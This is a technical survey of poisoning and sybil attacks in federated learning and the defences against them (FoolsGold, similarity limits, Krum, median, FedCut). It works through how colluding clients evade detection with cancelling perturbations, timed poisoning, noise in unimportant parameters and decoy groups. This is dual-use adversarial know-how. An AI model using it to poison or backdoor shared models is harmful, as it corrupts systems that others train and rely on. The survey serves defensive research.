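| Honest A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Sybil 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Sybil 2 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The server adds (5, 5, 0) to the model, so the third parameter, which only the sybils pushed, does not change. Without pardoning, client B's α would have been 0.40 and its final weight only 0.09. Adding a hundred more sybils with similar updates would not change these results.

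The outcome is worse for the five honest clients in the earlier k-means example, who send similar updates of (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1), (1.1, 0.1), (1.0, −0.2) and (1.1, 0.2). Even with no attacker present, FoolsGold gives the first and fifth clients a weight of 0 because their directions are only one degree apart. The second and fourth get 0.43, and only the third keeps full weight. The example exaggerates the problem, because updates with only two parameters have little room to differ. But it shows that FoolsGold penalises the clients whose updates are most alike in a round, and in a round without sybils those clients are honest.

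### The original tests

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets. They trained a one-layer model on MNIST. They used two pre-trained networks, the larger with 128 million parameters, on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs that they limited to the ten people who appear most often. KDDCup contains records of network traffic in 23 classes, some with five examples and some with over 280,000. The fourth dataset contains 1,500 Amazon reviews in 50 classes.

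In the basic set-up, there was one honest client per class, and it held all of that class's data. This gave 10 honest clients for MNIST and VGGFace2, 23 for KDDCup and 50 for Amazon. It is close to the best case for FoolsGold, since no two honest clients shared any class. (In separate tests with overlapping data, attack success stayed below 1%.)

The attacks ranged widely in size:

- one malicious client, on every dataset;
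- five sybils with the same goal, on every dataset;
- five groups of five sybils attacking at once, each with its own pair of classes, on all but KDDCup;
- five sybils on KDDCup, each relabelling a different kind of malicious traffic as normal;
- 990 sybils against 10 honest clients, on MNIST.

FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks while keeping test accuracy high. It withstood the 990 sybils, whereas any rule that trusts the largest cluster would have let them control the model. It also withstood the five simultaneous groups, because one other client with similar updates is enough to expose a sybil. The single malicious client was the hardest to stop, and on KDDCup FoolsGold made things worse by penalising an honest client as if the two were colluding.

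Fung and colleagues got these main results with a simplified version of FoolsGold that used neither the update history nor the weighting of important parameters. They evaluated those two parts separately. So the similarity of updates within a single round was enough to catch these sybils, at least when honest clients' data had nothing in common.

In the MNIST comparison, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean failed as sybils were added, but FoolsGold still worked with nine sybils, against both label flipping and the white-pixel backdoor. It penalised the attackers more heavily as their share grew, and it worked about as well whether clients sent single gradients or trained for several steps first.

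To find out what each part of FoolsGold contributes, they removed one at a time:

- Without the history, five MNIST sybils got through. To make their updates vary more, the experimenters had set 80% of their data to be poisoned and given them a batch size of one.
- Without pardoning, the KDDCup attack still failed, but errors rose, especially on the attacked classes. FoolsGold was penalising honest clients.
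- Without the logit step, the 990 sybils succeeded through sheer numbers.

Each part got one test, in conditions chosen to make it necessary, so the results say little about how much it would matter elsewhere.

The comparisons took less than 1.5 seconds per run of the algorithm with 50 clients. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 pairs for 50 clients to about 12.5 million for 5,000. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises the amount of computation this takes and the memory needed to store the models, although FoolsGold was far more resistant to sybils than plain averaging in its test on CIFAR-10.

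### A lone attacker has nobody to resemble

FoolsGold cannot tell a single malicious client from an honest client with unusual data. Both send updates unlike everyone else's, so both keep full weight. One attacker might not achieve much against a large group of honest clients with overlapping data, but one was enough to do damage in the MNIST set-up. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) reported in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that, with plain averaging, one malicious client among ten honest ones made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two points.

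Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which looks for outliers. They ran two attacks on MNIST at once, one by five sybils with a shared goal and the other by a sixth malicious client whose update pointed straight at its own poisoned model. FoolsGold alone missed the sixth client, and Multi-Krum alone, set to expect one attacker, failed to stop the five sybils. Together, the two defences stopped both attacks.

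Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum loses some of FoolsGold's appeal, because Multi-Krum requires an estimate of the number of attackers. In this experiment, the experimenters supplied the correct number. When set to expect one attacker, Multi-Krum removes one update per round even if every client is honest, and that update probably comes from a client with unusual data. If two attackers worked separately towards different goals, Multi-Krum could remove only one of their updates per round, and FoolsGold might not flag the other.

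### What later tests found

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested FoolsGold against untargeted poisoning, which it was not designed to stop. With 20% of clients malicious, five attacks that rely on coordination each lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than 5 points. Their own attack, in which the malicious clients never communicate, lowered it by 36 points. Each attacker computes an honest update from its own data, then shifts it backwards by a distance it estimates from past changes in the shared model.

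These attackers all aim to damage the model, but there are many ways to do that, and attackers with different data need not choose the same one. The argument for FoolsGold is stronger for a targeted attack, where every attacker has to produce the same specific mistake.

Coordinated attackers sometimes escaped too. On CIFAR-10, an attack called MPAF, in which one adversary runs a group of fake clients, reduced accuracy by 52 points despite FoolsGold. Mouri and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 1% to 30%. FoolsGold did badly at low shares, better at intermediate ones, and worse again at high ones. This is hard to reconcile with Fung and colleagues' finding that larger groups are easier to catch, although the attacks were different.

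The choice of dataset probably explains some of the gap. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed evaluations of defences. They found that about 30% of the papers used only MNIST, which they consider intrinsically robust to poisoning, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. Fung and colleagues used four datasets, but they ran the comparison with other defences, the test with 990 sybils and two of the three component tests on MNIST with a one-layer model.

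### A fixed limit on similarity

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, also treat similarity as evidence of collusion, but with a fixed limit. The server rejects any client whose update has a cosine similarity above 0.8 (an angle below about 37 degrees) with at least one other client's update.

Wan and colleagues chose a fixed limit because they also wanted to catch lone attackers. Defences against colluders penalise the most similar clients and defences against lone attackers penalise the least similar, so they argue that simply running both would reject honest clients for being either too similar or too different. Fung and colleagues did combine FoolsGold and Multi-Krum successfully, but in a single test with the right settings. With a fixed limit, the first filter removes nobody if no two updates are too close, and a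 second filter can then look for outliers.

The full defence has four parts:

1. The server prefers clients with a good record, both overall and in the last ten rounds they took part in.
2. It applies the 0.8 limit.
3. It scores the remaining clients by how far they deviate along the main direction in which the updates vary, splits the scores into two groups with k-means, and discards the higher-scoring group unless the two groups point in similar enough directions.
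4. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce past trusted updates, to clean up updates that it reconstructs poorly.

In the four-client example above, the 0.8 limit gives the same result as FoolsGold, rejecting the two sybils and keeping client B, whose highest similarity is 0.60. In the k-means example, it rejects all five honest clients, because even the least similar pair has a similarity of 0.92. FoolsGold would have kept one of those clients at full weight.

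Wan and colleagues say that honest updates are never extremely similar in practice, even when the clients' data are IID. They cite earlier papers for this, including the FoolsGold paper, but report no measurements of their own. The measurements in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* support the claim for clients that send single gradients, but contradict it for clients that train for a while on IID data before sending an update. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, clients trained for three passes over their data before sending an update.

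Their results suggest that the limit still did little harm in their set-up. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and 30% of clients malicious, the defence reached 75.2% accuracy, against 76.9% for plain averaging with no attack. It could hardly have done so while rejecting most honest clients. This may be because each client had only 1,000 to 1,500 images, and updates from small samples are noisier and therefore less alike. Clients with more data could easily cross the limit, so an operator would need to measure how similar honest clients' updates are before relying on 0.8.

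The tests used 50 clients, 15 of them malicious. The hardest attack was "little is enough", in which colluders add a small, carefully chosen disturbance to an honest-looking update and all send nearly the same result. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the four-part defence kept accuracy at 73.4%, close to the 75.5% reached without an attack. The best of five other defences reached 56.2%. FoolsGold was not one of the five, so the tests do not directly compare the two ways of using similarity.

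Without the 0.8 filter, accuracy under this attack fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The other three parts alone still beat every rival, so most of the advantage came from them. The filter made much less difference under the other attacks, and almost none when the malicious clients worked independently. When half the attackers used "little is enough" and half flipped labels, the full defence reached 73.5%.

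The 0.8 limit does not depend on an honest majority, but the defence as a whole does, because it looks for outliers after applying the limit. Accuracy was still 71.6% with 48% of clients malicious, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it falls once attackers dominate.

The limit also lets attackers remove honest clients. Wan and colleagues assume an adversary who may know the other clients' updates. Such an adversary could have one colluder send a copy of an honest client's update, and the server would reject both. If several honest updates lay within 37 degrees of the copy, the server would reject all of them, and the adversary would lose only one malicious client.

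Attackers can avoid exclusion by making their updates less similar. Suppose two colluders start with the same malicious update, and each adds a private part half as long, perpendicular to both the shared update and the other's private part. Their similarity drops from 1 to 0.8, and both updates pass.

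## Why would attackers who share a goal send different updates?

Colluding clients who share a goal need to send different updates when the server tests for similarity, because identical updates are the easiest for such a test to find. Otherwise, they have a good reason to send the same update, since the effects of identical updates add up in full. Under several robust averaging rules, this is even the best strategy. Sending different updates reduces their influence by an amount that depends on how long an update the server allows and how much honest updates differ.

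### The case for sending the same update

For each parameter, a median depends on how many values lie on each side of it and not on how far away they are. Attackers can therefore move it by lining up together on one side. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this idea, in which every malicious client sends the same slightly shifted update. With n clients, m of them malicious, the attackers:

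1. train honestly on their own data, and use the results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across all clients;
2. work out how many honest clients must lie beyond the malicious value for it to become the median, which is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m;
3. find the largest z for which a normal distribution has less than a share (n − s)/n of its values below z;
4. all send μ + zσ for every parameter.

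With 24 malicious clients out of 50, s is 2, the share is 0.96 and z is 1.75. Suppose all 24 attackers send μ + 1.75σ. If two honest clients have values above that and the other 24 have values below it, the median equals the value the attackers sent. A trimmed mean that averages the values closest to the median gives the same result, because 24 clients reported that number. If half the attackers sent μ − 1.75σ instead, the median would stay near μ.

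The formula slightly overestimates how far the attackers can deviate. It applies the remaining 4% to all 50 clients, but only the 26 honest ones follow the distribution, so on average just one of them lies above 1.75σ. For two to lie above it, z would have to be about 1.43. With either value, the median ends up near the top of the honest values.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum and by 45% with a trimmed mean, measured relative to the 59.6% that the model reached without an attack. With Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum and a trimmed mean, it fell by 52%. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest clients diluted the shift. The same pattern appeared when the attackers planted a backdoor with a small bright square as its trigger. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor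 worked 7% of the time under plain averaging and between 81% and 95% of the time under the three robust rules. (A single large update still defeats plain averaging.)

Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so attackers can beat it by supplying those neighbours themselves. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), one malicious client sends a model that moves every parameter against the direction of honest training. The others send models within a small distance of that one. The attackers look for the largest movement that Krum will still select, starting from an upper bound and halving it until Krum selects the malicious model.

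In the default set-up of Fang and colleagues, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, so Krum scored each client by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the crafted model, 19 of those neighbours are near-copies that add almost nothing to the score. The score therefore comes almost entirely from 59 distances to honest clients, while an honest client's score usually includes 78 sizeable distances. This makes the crafted model look more central than it is. On MNIST, the attack raised Krum's error rate from 11% to 77% when the attackers knew every honest model, and to 75% when they knew only their own clients' data.

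In Fang and colleagues' attacks on the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients pick random numbers for each parameter, so their updates are not exact copies. The numbers come from a range just beyond the honest values, always on the side that opposes honest training. When the attackers have to estimate that range, they use three to four standard deviations from the mean, which leaves very little variety. If the numbers are spread evenly over the range, any two malicious clients' deviations from the mean have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

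One of their comparisons shows that varied updates do little harm unless they share a direction. In a "Gaussian attack", each malicious client draws its parameters at random from the spread of honest values. The resulting updates vary widely, but on MNIST they left the error rate within about a point of its normal level under all three rules.

Researchers still design attacks in which the malicious clients resemble each other. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give all the malicious clients one target model and produce poisoned images whose gradients point from the current model towards it. By default, 20 of 50 clients are malicious and each creates five sybils, which makes 120 malicious clients and 30 honest ones. The server in their algorithm takes a weighted average of the models without checking whether clients resemble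 each other.

### Why likeness gives the group away

FoolsGold would give a weight of 0 to the 24 identical updates in Baruch and colleagues' example, and Wan and colleagues' 0.8 limit would reject them all. Both defences would also catch near-copies if the distance between them were small compared with the length of the updates. According to Wan and colleagues, the core idea behind every colluding attack they reviewed is to make the malicious updates as similar as possible.

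Critics of FoolsGold disagree about when this test is reliable. Baruch and colleagues objected that it depends heavily on non-IID data, so it would not help when all clients draw their data from one distribution. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a newer backdoor defence, makes the opposite complaint, that FoolsGold performs poorly on non-IID data because honest updates may also align. Both objections can be right, because FoolsGold works best when each honest client's data differ from everyone else's, and non-IID data can still include several clients with the same unusual features.

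Colluders facing a similarity test can no longer send identical updates, but they still want the sum of their updates to point in the direction that identical updates would have.

### Perturbations that cancel

Fung and colleagues found a way for pairs of sybils to send different updates without changing their combined effect. Suppose both want to send the malicious update a. The adversary draws a vector z unrelated to the attack, and one sybil sends a + z while the other sends a − z. The two updates still sum to 2a.

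For example, let a = (1, 0) and z = (0, 3). The sybils send (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8$$

Two copies of a would have a similarity of 1. The sum is (2, 0) in both cases, so a server that simply adds the updates moves the model equally far. But under a similarity test, the two clients sending different updates would seem to want nearly opposite things.

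Larger groups can use several mutually perpendicular perturbations, each paired with its negative. If the perturbations are three times as long as a, two sybils from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1, which is low enough to pass both FoolsGold and the 0.8 limit.

The method works only if the server picks both members of a pair in the same round. If the server picks 10% of the clients at random, it picks both about 1% of the time and exactly one about 18% of the time. When it picks only one, that client's perturbation goes into the model with nothing to cancel it.

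Each sybil also has to use the same perturbation in every round, because FoolsGold compares running totals of past updates. If the pair above drew a fresh z each round, always three times as long as a, the perturbations would largely cancel within each sybil's total. The similarity between the two totals would then rise from −0.8 after one round to about 0.83 after 100, whereas a fixed z would keep it at −0.8.

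The main drawback is that adding z makes each update √10, or about 3.16, times as long as a. This doesn't matter against FoolsGold alone, which sets no limit on length because Fung and colleagues left oversized updates to other defences. If the server also clips every update to length 1, the sybils' updates become (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). The perturbations still cancel, but each sybil now pushes the model forward by only 0.32, about a third as far as a copy of a would.

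### What diversity costs in general

Fung and colleagues describe a trade-off in which malicious updates become less focused on the attack as they become less alike. A short calculation, not taken from any of the papers, quantifies this trade-off for any group of attackers whose updates are limited in length.

Suppose n malicious updates u₁, …, uₙ all have length 1 and no two have a cosine similarity above s. Because the lengths are 1, the cosine similarity of two updates is just their dot product. The squared length of their average ū is therefore

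$$\|\bar{u}\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j\Big) \le \frac{n + n(n-1)s}{n^2} = s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

The first sum is n, and the second has n(n − 1) terms, none larger than s. So the average can be no longer than

$$\sqrt{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

The attackers' average push towards the shared goal can't exceed this length, however they arrange their updates. The table gives the limit for 20 attackers, and the number of attackers needed to match the total push of 20 attackers sending identical updates while staying below the same similarity.

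| Highest similarity between any two attackers | Longest possible average of 20 updates | Attackers needed to match 20 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.8 (the fixed limit of Wan and colleagues) | 0.90 | 23 |
| 0.38 (full weight in FoolsGold) | 0.64 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 59 |
| 0 (all perpendicular) | 0.22 | 400 |

Under the 0.8 limit, the attackers can keep 90% of their push and make up the rest with three more clients. FoolsGold is stricter. With its usual settings, it gives full weight to any client whose highest similarity to another client is below about 0.38, as long as some other client resembles nobody. Twenty attackers who stay just below that threshold can keep up to 64% of their push. The loss of push becomes severe only when the updates must be nearly perpendicular.

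The pair of sybils with updates (1, 3) and (1, −3) reaches this limit exactly, since s = −0.8 and n = 2 give √0.1, or about 0.32. Larger groups of cancelling pairs fall short of it. If 20 sybils form ten pairs, again with perturbations three times as long as a, their highest similarity is 0.1 and each keeps only 0.32 of its push, while the limit is 0.38. This is because opposite perturbations separate the members of a pair more than necessary. An adversary would do better to spread all 20 perturbations evenly, so that they still sum to zero but any two sybils are equally far apart.

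The calculation assumes that the server limits the length of updates and weights all clients equally. Without the limit, attackers can make their updates longer, as the sybils in the example do before clipping.

### Honest updates obey the same limit

The calculation also applies to honest updates. When they point in different directions, the server's average is much shorter than the individual updates.

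*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured this without any attackers. In one task, clients trained a model to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and each client held one user's posts. With 50 clients per round, their updates were on average almost perpendicular to each other. As more clients took part, the length of the average update shrank roughly with the square root of their number, so four times as many clients roughly halved its length. The calculation above gives the same rule when s is 0. Other tasks and training methods gave similar results.

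Attackers in such a system can send quite different updates and still have a large combined effect. Suppose 80 honest clients send perpendicular updates of length 1, which sum to a vector of length √80, or about 8.9. Twenty identical malicious updates of length 1 sum to a vector of length 20, which overwhelms the honest sum, but they are easy to spot. If no two malicious updates have a similarity above 0.1, their sum can still have length 7.6, nearly as long as the honest sum. Even if they are all perpendicular to each other, their sum has length 4.5, half that of the honest sum from a quarter as many clients. These figures somewhat overstate the attackers' influence, because real honest updates share at least a weak common direction, which matters more with more clients and rounds.

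The attackers' updates therefore only need to vary as much as honest clients' updates do, which depends on the system. When clients train for a while on IID data, their updates can be almost parallel. A similarity test that accepts such updates must also accept near-copies from attackers, and adding large perturbations would only make the attackers' updates stand out.

Attackers can't see honest updates, so they have to estimate how varied those are. Hijacked clients can train on their owners' clean data and compare the results. Estimating is harder for sybils without real data. *DarkFed* (2024) describes a backdoor attack in which fake clients imitate the length, distribution and consistency of honest updates. The attack's training penalises long updates and rewards similarity to simulated honest ones. *DarkFed* also warns that simulated honest models may differ substantially from real ones,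 which would steer the malicious updates the wrong way and make the attack easier to detect.

### Hiding noise in parameters that do not matter

Fung and colleagues tested the cancelling perturbations against FoolsGold on MNIST. Many MNIST pixels are always black, so sybils have plenty of unimportant parameters to perturb, and noise in those parameters does no damage even if it fails to cancel.

The experimenters varied the share of parameters that FoolsGold compared, from all of them down to the most important 0.1%, which left only eight. Five sybils carried out the attack:

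- When FoolsGold compared all the parameters, the attack succeeded.
- When it compared fewer than about 10%, the attack success rate fell to almost zero. The perturbations no longer affected the comparison, and the shared malicious part gave the sybils away.
- When it compared only about 1%, the model's accuracy began to suffer. With so few parameters to compare, honest clients looked as if they were colluding too.

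Weighting the parameters by size did about as well as ignoring a fixed share of the smallest ones, with that share set to its best value. With weighting, the operator doesn't have to find the best share, which is likely to differ between models.

The experiment shows that FoolsGold can ignore noise in unimportant parameters, but it is weaker evidence about sybils who perturb the important ones. Two sybils who send a + z and a − z would still contribute 2a in total, wherever z is placed, as long as the server receives both updates, weights them equally and clips neither. Perturbing important parameters would be riskier, because any noise that failed to cancel would damage the model and could alert the operator.

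### Poisoning only when it is safe

Sybils can also become less alike by limiting when they send poisoned updates. Fung and colleagues designed an attack on FoolsGold's memory in which the sybils calculate the similarity of their own past updates, as the server does, and send poisoned updates only while it is below a threshold M. A low M keeps them hidden, but they poison the model less often.

Poisoning only some of the time requires extra identities. If each sybil sends a poisoned update only a quarter of the time, the adversary needs four sybils to have the influence of one that poisons in every round. If the updates in a round must also differ, that adds a further burden.

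Fung and colleagues combined this timing with the cancelling perturbations and ran the attack with two sybils on MNIST. FoolsGold used its soft weighting of important parameters, its best defence against the perturbations. With the threshold M above about 0.27, it detected and removed every attack. With a lower M, the sybils escaped detection, and the attack's success depended on having enough of them to outweigh the honest clients who held the targeted data. The researchers accept that an adversary with enough sybils and a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold.

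They also point out that the adversary would struggle to choose M, because the right value depends on the number of honest clients, their data and the number of parameters FoolsGold compares, none of which the adversary knows. This uncertainty makes the attack less efficient but may not prevent it. Where identities are easy to create, an adversary can set M well below 0.27 and use more sybils than necessary.

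In the conclusion of their 2018 preprint, Fung and colleagues wrote that FoolsGold outperformed earlier defences against attacks including sybils that add intelligent noise and sybils that limit how often they poison. By 2020, they named both among the strategies that FoolsGold does not handle well.

### Louder noise

Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, measured how much noise the attack needs. They used MNIST, the same kind of one-layer model and 40 clients with IID data, 4 to 20 of them malicious. The attackers trained on 1s labelled as 7s and worked in groups of four. For each group, the adversary drew two perpendicular noise vectors, N₁ and N₂, and the four members used N₁, N₂, −N₁ and −N₂, so their noise summed to zero if they all scaled it equally.

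Each attacker replaces the least important 10% of the values in its update with noise, rather than adding noise to the whole update. To set the size of the noise, it multiplies the average size of the values in its update by a number called the noise scale. An attack counted as successful if the model ended up recognising no 1s. Each result covers 20 runs.

Without noise, FoolsGold stopped the attack. As the noise scale rose, the attack succeeded more often, until it worked every time. Larger groups of attackers needed less noise. In two examples with 12 attackers, the attack failed at a noise scale of 10 and succeeded at 100. More noise also made successful attacks faster. At a scale of 80, the model took an average of 168 rounds to stop recognising 1s, compared with 36 rounds at a scale of 110.

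The speed comes from a side effect of how FoolsGold compares clients with each other. The honest clients here had similar data, so once the attackers resemble other clients less than the honest clients do, FoolsGold lowers the honest clients' weights instead. Siriwardhana and colleagues report that with enough noise the model learns only from the attackers. Under FoolsGold's formula, an honest client's weight would drop to 0 if its similarity to another honest client exceeded 0.62 while the attackers resembled no other client.

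The attackers added noise only to unimportant parameters, a case that FoolsGold's weighting of important parameters is meant to handle. Siriwardhana and colleagues acknowledge that remedy but give two reasons to look for another. First, attackers can also add noise to important parameters, though this makes the attack somewhat less effective. Second, the server would need its own data to find the important parameters, but this doesn't apply to FoolsGold, which identifies them from the shared model.

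Their own remedy relies on the noise having to be large. The server sorts clients into two clusters by the average size of the values in their updates. If the ratio between the two clusters' averages exceeds a threshold, the server discards the cluster with the larger values. Otherwise it runs FoolsGold. With 12 attackers and noise scales from 80 to 120, thresholds of up to 1.5 stopped the attack in nearly every run. With a threshold of 2, the server usually fell back on FoolsGold at the larger noise scales, and at a scale of 120 the defence stopped the attack only 10% of the time.

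If the threshold is close to 1, the server will discard a cluster in almost every round, even when there are no attackers, because the ratio is never below 1. Two-cluster k-means has the same fault. Siriwardhana and colleagues tested the remedy only with 12 attackers. Larger groups can beat FoolsGold with weaker noise, which would lower the ratio, possibly below the threshold.

Clipping would exploit the same weakness without having to classify clients. It limits the length of each update, so the larger the noise an attacker adds, the less length remains for the poisoned part. Unlike discarding a cluster, clipping also keeps honest clients in the round.

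### When variety costs nothing, or nobody needs it

Some attackers' updates differ without any added noise. *BAGEL* (2023) tested backdoors in federated contrastive learning, in which clients train a network to represent data usefully without labels. In its centralised attack, the malicious clients sent similar updates, and FoolsGold kept the attack success rate low. In its decentralised attack, they sent distinct updates, which escaped FoolsGold's penalty and made the attack more successful. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), which studied backdoors in federated models of graph data, found that FoolsGold failed to detect the malicious updates. The paper suggests that these updates may already have been dissimilar enough to blend in with the honest ones, in which case the attackers did not need to disguise them.

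Attackers also have reason to send different updates when they don't know the server's defence. The small shift used by Baruch and colleagues works well against robust rules but poorly against plain averaging, where one huge update is enough. They propose having one malicious client send the huge update while the rest send the small shift. The group then has a chance against either kind of server, though a robust rule will probably ignore the client that sends the huge update.

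An attacker who knows enough may not need a group. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks on 13 defences by an adversary who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round. Breaking each defence took at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes only one. A client attacking alone doesn't have to make its update differ from an accomplice's, so it can use the whole update for the attack. Few real attackers know that much, and those who know less need more clients.

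Fenaux and colleagues classify attacks by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. They argue that outlier tests and robust averaging work better as this distance grows. Cancelling perturbations don't change the distance, because they leave the average malicious update where it was, but they move each malicious update further from the honest ones. In the earlier example, the sybils send (1, 3) and (1, −3), while an honest client might send (1.0, 0.2). The perturbations make the sybils' updates less alike, but an outlier test such as Krum or FLAME's clustering would reject them more easily than two copies of (1, 0).

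## What happens when the attackers split into several groups?

Colluding clients can also split into groups, each with its own attack vector. The members of a group send nearly the same update, so they use none of its length to make themselves look different from each other, but the attackers as a whole no longer form one cluster. This is a problem for any server that sorts clients into two clusters and expects one to contain the honest clients and the other the attackers. If there are two groups of attackers, the honest clients make a third group, so at least two of the three have to share a cluster, and the honest clients may be one of them.

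Nguyen and colleagues avoided a fixed number of clusters in FLAME because attackers can split into several groups. In their illustration, some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models to confuse the clustering. Two-cluster k-means then puts all the poisoned models in the same cluster as the honest ones. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in more detail in *FedCut* and proposed a defence that estimates the number of groups before choosing which one to keep.

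### Four kinds of attack

Gu and colleagues classify attacks by where the malicious updates lie in relation to the honest ones. They assume that every honest update lies within some distance κ of the honest average, and that κ grows as the clients' data become more varied. They distinguish four kinds of attack:

- **Scattered** ("non-collusion"): the malicious updates lie more than κ from the honest average and far from each other. Clients that send random noise are an example.
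- **Grouped** ("collusion-diff"): the malicious updates also lie more than κ away, but they form one or more tight groups.
- **Mimicking** ("collusion-mimic"): the malicious updates stay within κ and are almost identical. For example, all the attackers may copy one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much influence.
- **Mixed**: the attackers combine any of the other kinds.

The list leaves out attackers who stay within κ but send different updates. These attackers matter because neither FedCut's proof nor its tests cover them adequately.

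### An example with eighteen numbers

Gu and colleagues illustrate the effect of splitting with an example in which each update is a single number. Ten honest clients and eight attackers take part. The honest clients send values scattered around 0.1, so the model should move slightly upwards.

If all eight attackers send about −2, two-cluster k-means separates them from the honest clients. The server keeps the larger cluster, whose average is 0.1.

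Now suppose four attackers send −2 and four send 4. The honest values are 2.1 away from the group at −2 and 3.9 away from the group at 4, so k-means puts the honest clients together with the attackers at −2. The server discards the group at 4 and averages the other 14 values:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 + 4 \times (-2)}{14} = -0.5$$

The model moves in the wrong direction because k-means has removed the attackers who were offsetting their accomplices' damage. With no defence, the average of the 18 values would have been 0.5, which is five times too large but has the right sign.

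The group at 4 is a decoy, and it can be smaller. With two attackers at 4 and six at −2, the best two-cluster split still puts the honest clients in the same cluster as the group at −2, and the average falls to −0.69. One decoy is enough if it sends 5 instead of 4. But the decoys need to be on the opposite side of the honest clients from the other attackers. If four attackers send −2 and four send −3, k-means puts all eight in one cluster and the server discards them.

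Gu and colleagues ran the example 1,000 times with fresh random values, and the mimics all sent the lowest honest value. The paper defines a defence's tolerance rate as the share of runs in which it produced an average with the right sign.

| | Scattered | One group | Two groups | Mimicking | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cluster k-means | 70.5% | 99.0% | 3.5% | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Krum | 96.0% | 34.5% | 86.1% | 29.6% | 59.5% |
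| Median | 96.2% | 29.5% | 89.3% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.6% | 27.5% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| FedCut | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 95.9% |

Splitting the attackers into groups defeats k-means but makes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum work better. With eight attackers at −2, the median of the 18 values falls between the two lowest honest values, which are often negative. With four attackers on each side of the honest values, the median falls in the middle of them. An adversary therefore needs some idea of which defence the server uses, because the best attack on k-means works poorly against the median.

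Krum's 34.5% against one group is odd. With eight attackers among 18 clients, Krum's usual formula scores each client by its eight nearest neighbours. An attacker has only seven accomplices, so its eighth neighbour is an honest client at a distance of about 2. That should give the attacker a much worse score than a typical honest client, so Krum should select an honest value. The result would make sense if Krum had used fewer neighbours.

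The tolerance rate is also lenient, since it ignores the size of the average. From some starting points, k-means instead groups the honest clients with the attackers at 4. The average is then 1.21, about twelve times too large, but still counts as a success.

### Tests on trained models

The larger tests used three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The main set-up had 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, with IID data. The paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10, giving 30 attackers in the results caption but 30 clients with six attackers in the training settings.

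In the multi-group attack, the malicious clients formed four groups. Each group centred its updates on the honest average plus an offset of its own, and its members varied only slightly around that centre. Gu and colleagues compared the accuracy of the trained models:

| Accuracy under the four-group attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cluster k-means | 43.2% | 76.9% | 10.5% |
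| Median | 79.5% | 71.2% | 9.7% |
| Krum | 90.3% | 84.7% | 63.3% |
| FLTrust | 89.4% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| FedCut | 92.3% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 92.5% | 90.1% | 69.4% |

Under the four-group attack, k-means was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as guessing among the ten classes. It worked well against a single group, with accuracy of 92.2% on MNIST and 65.3% on CIFAR-10 when all the attackers sent the same vector of ones. The split probably explains the difference, but the attackers also sent different updates in the two attacks, and Gu and colleagues did not test a one-group version of the four-group attack.

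Two tables report the MNIST figure for k-means as 43.2%, but one gives an error margin of ±20.8 points and the other ±8.4. Even at the top of the wider margin, k-means would be far behind FedCut.

Like FedCut, Krum and FLTrust withstood the split, staying within about 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy without an attack on all three datasets. FLTrust slightly outperformed FedCut on CIFAR-10. FLTrust evaluates updates using the server's own data, so the number of attacker groups makes no difference. When 30 of 100 clients are malicious, Krum scores each client by its distance to its 68 nearest neighbours. A group of seven or eight attackers can supply only a few of those neighbours, so splitting up makes it harder for attackers to appear central.

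However, an attack that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum reduced its accuracy to 41.1% on MNIST and about 10% on the other two datasets.

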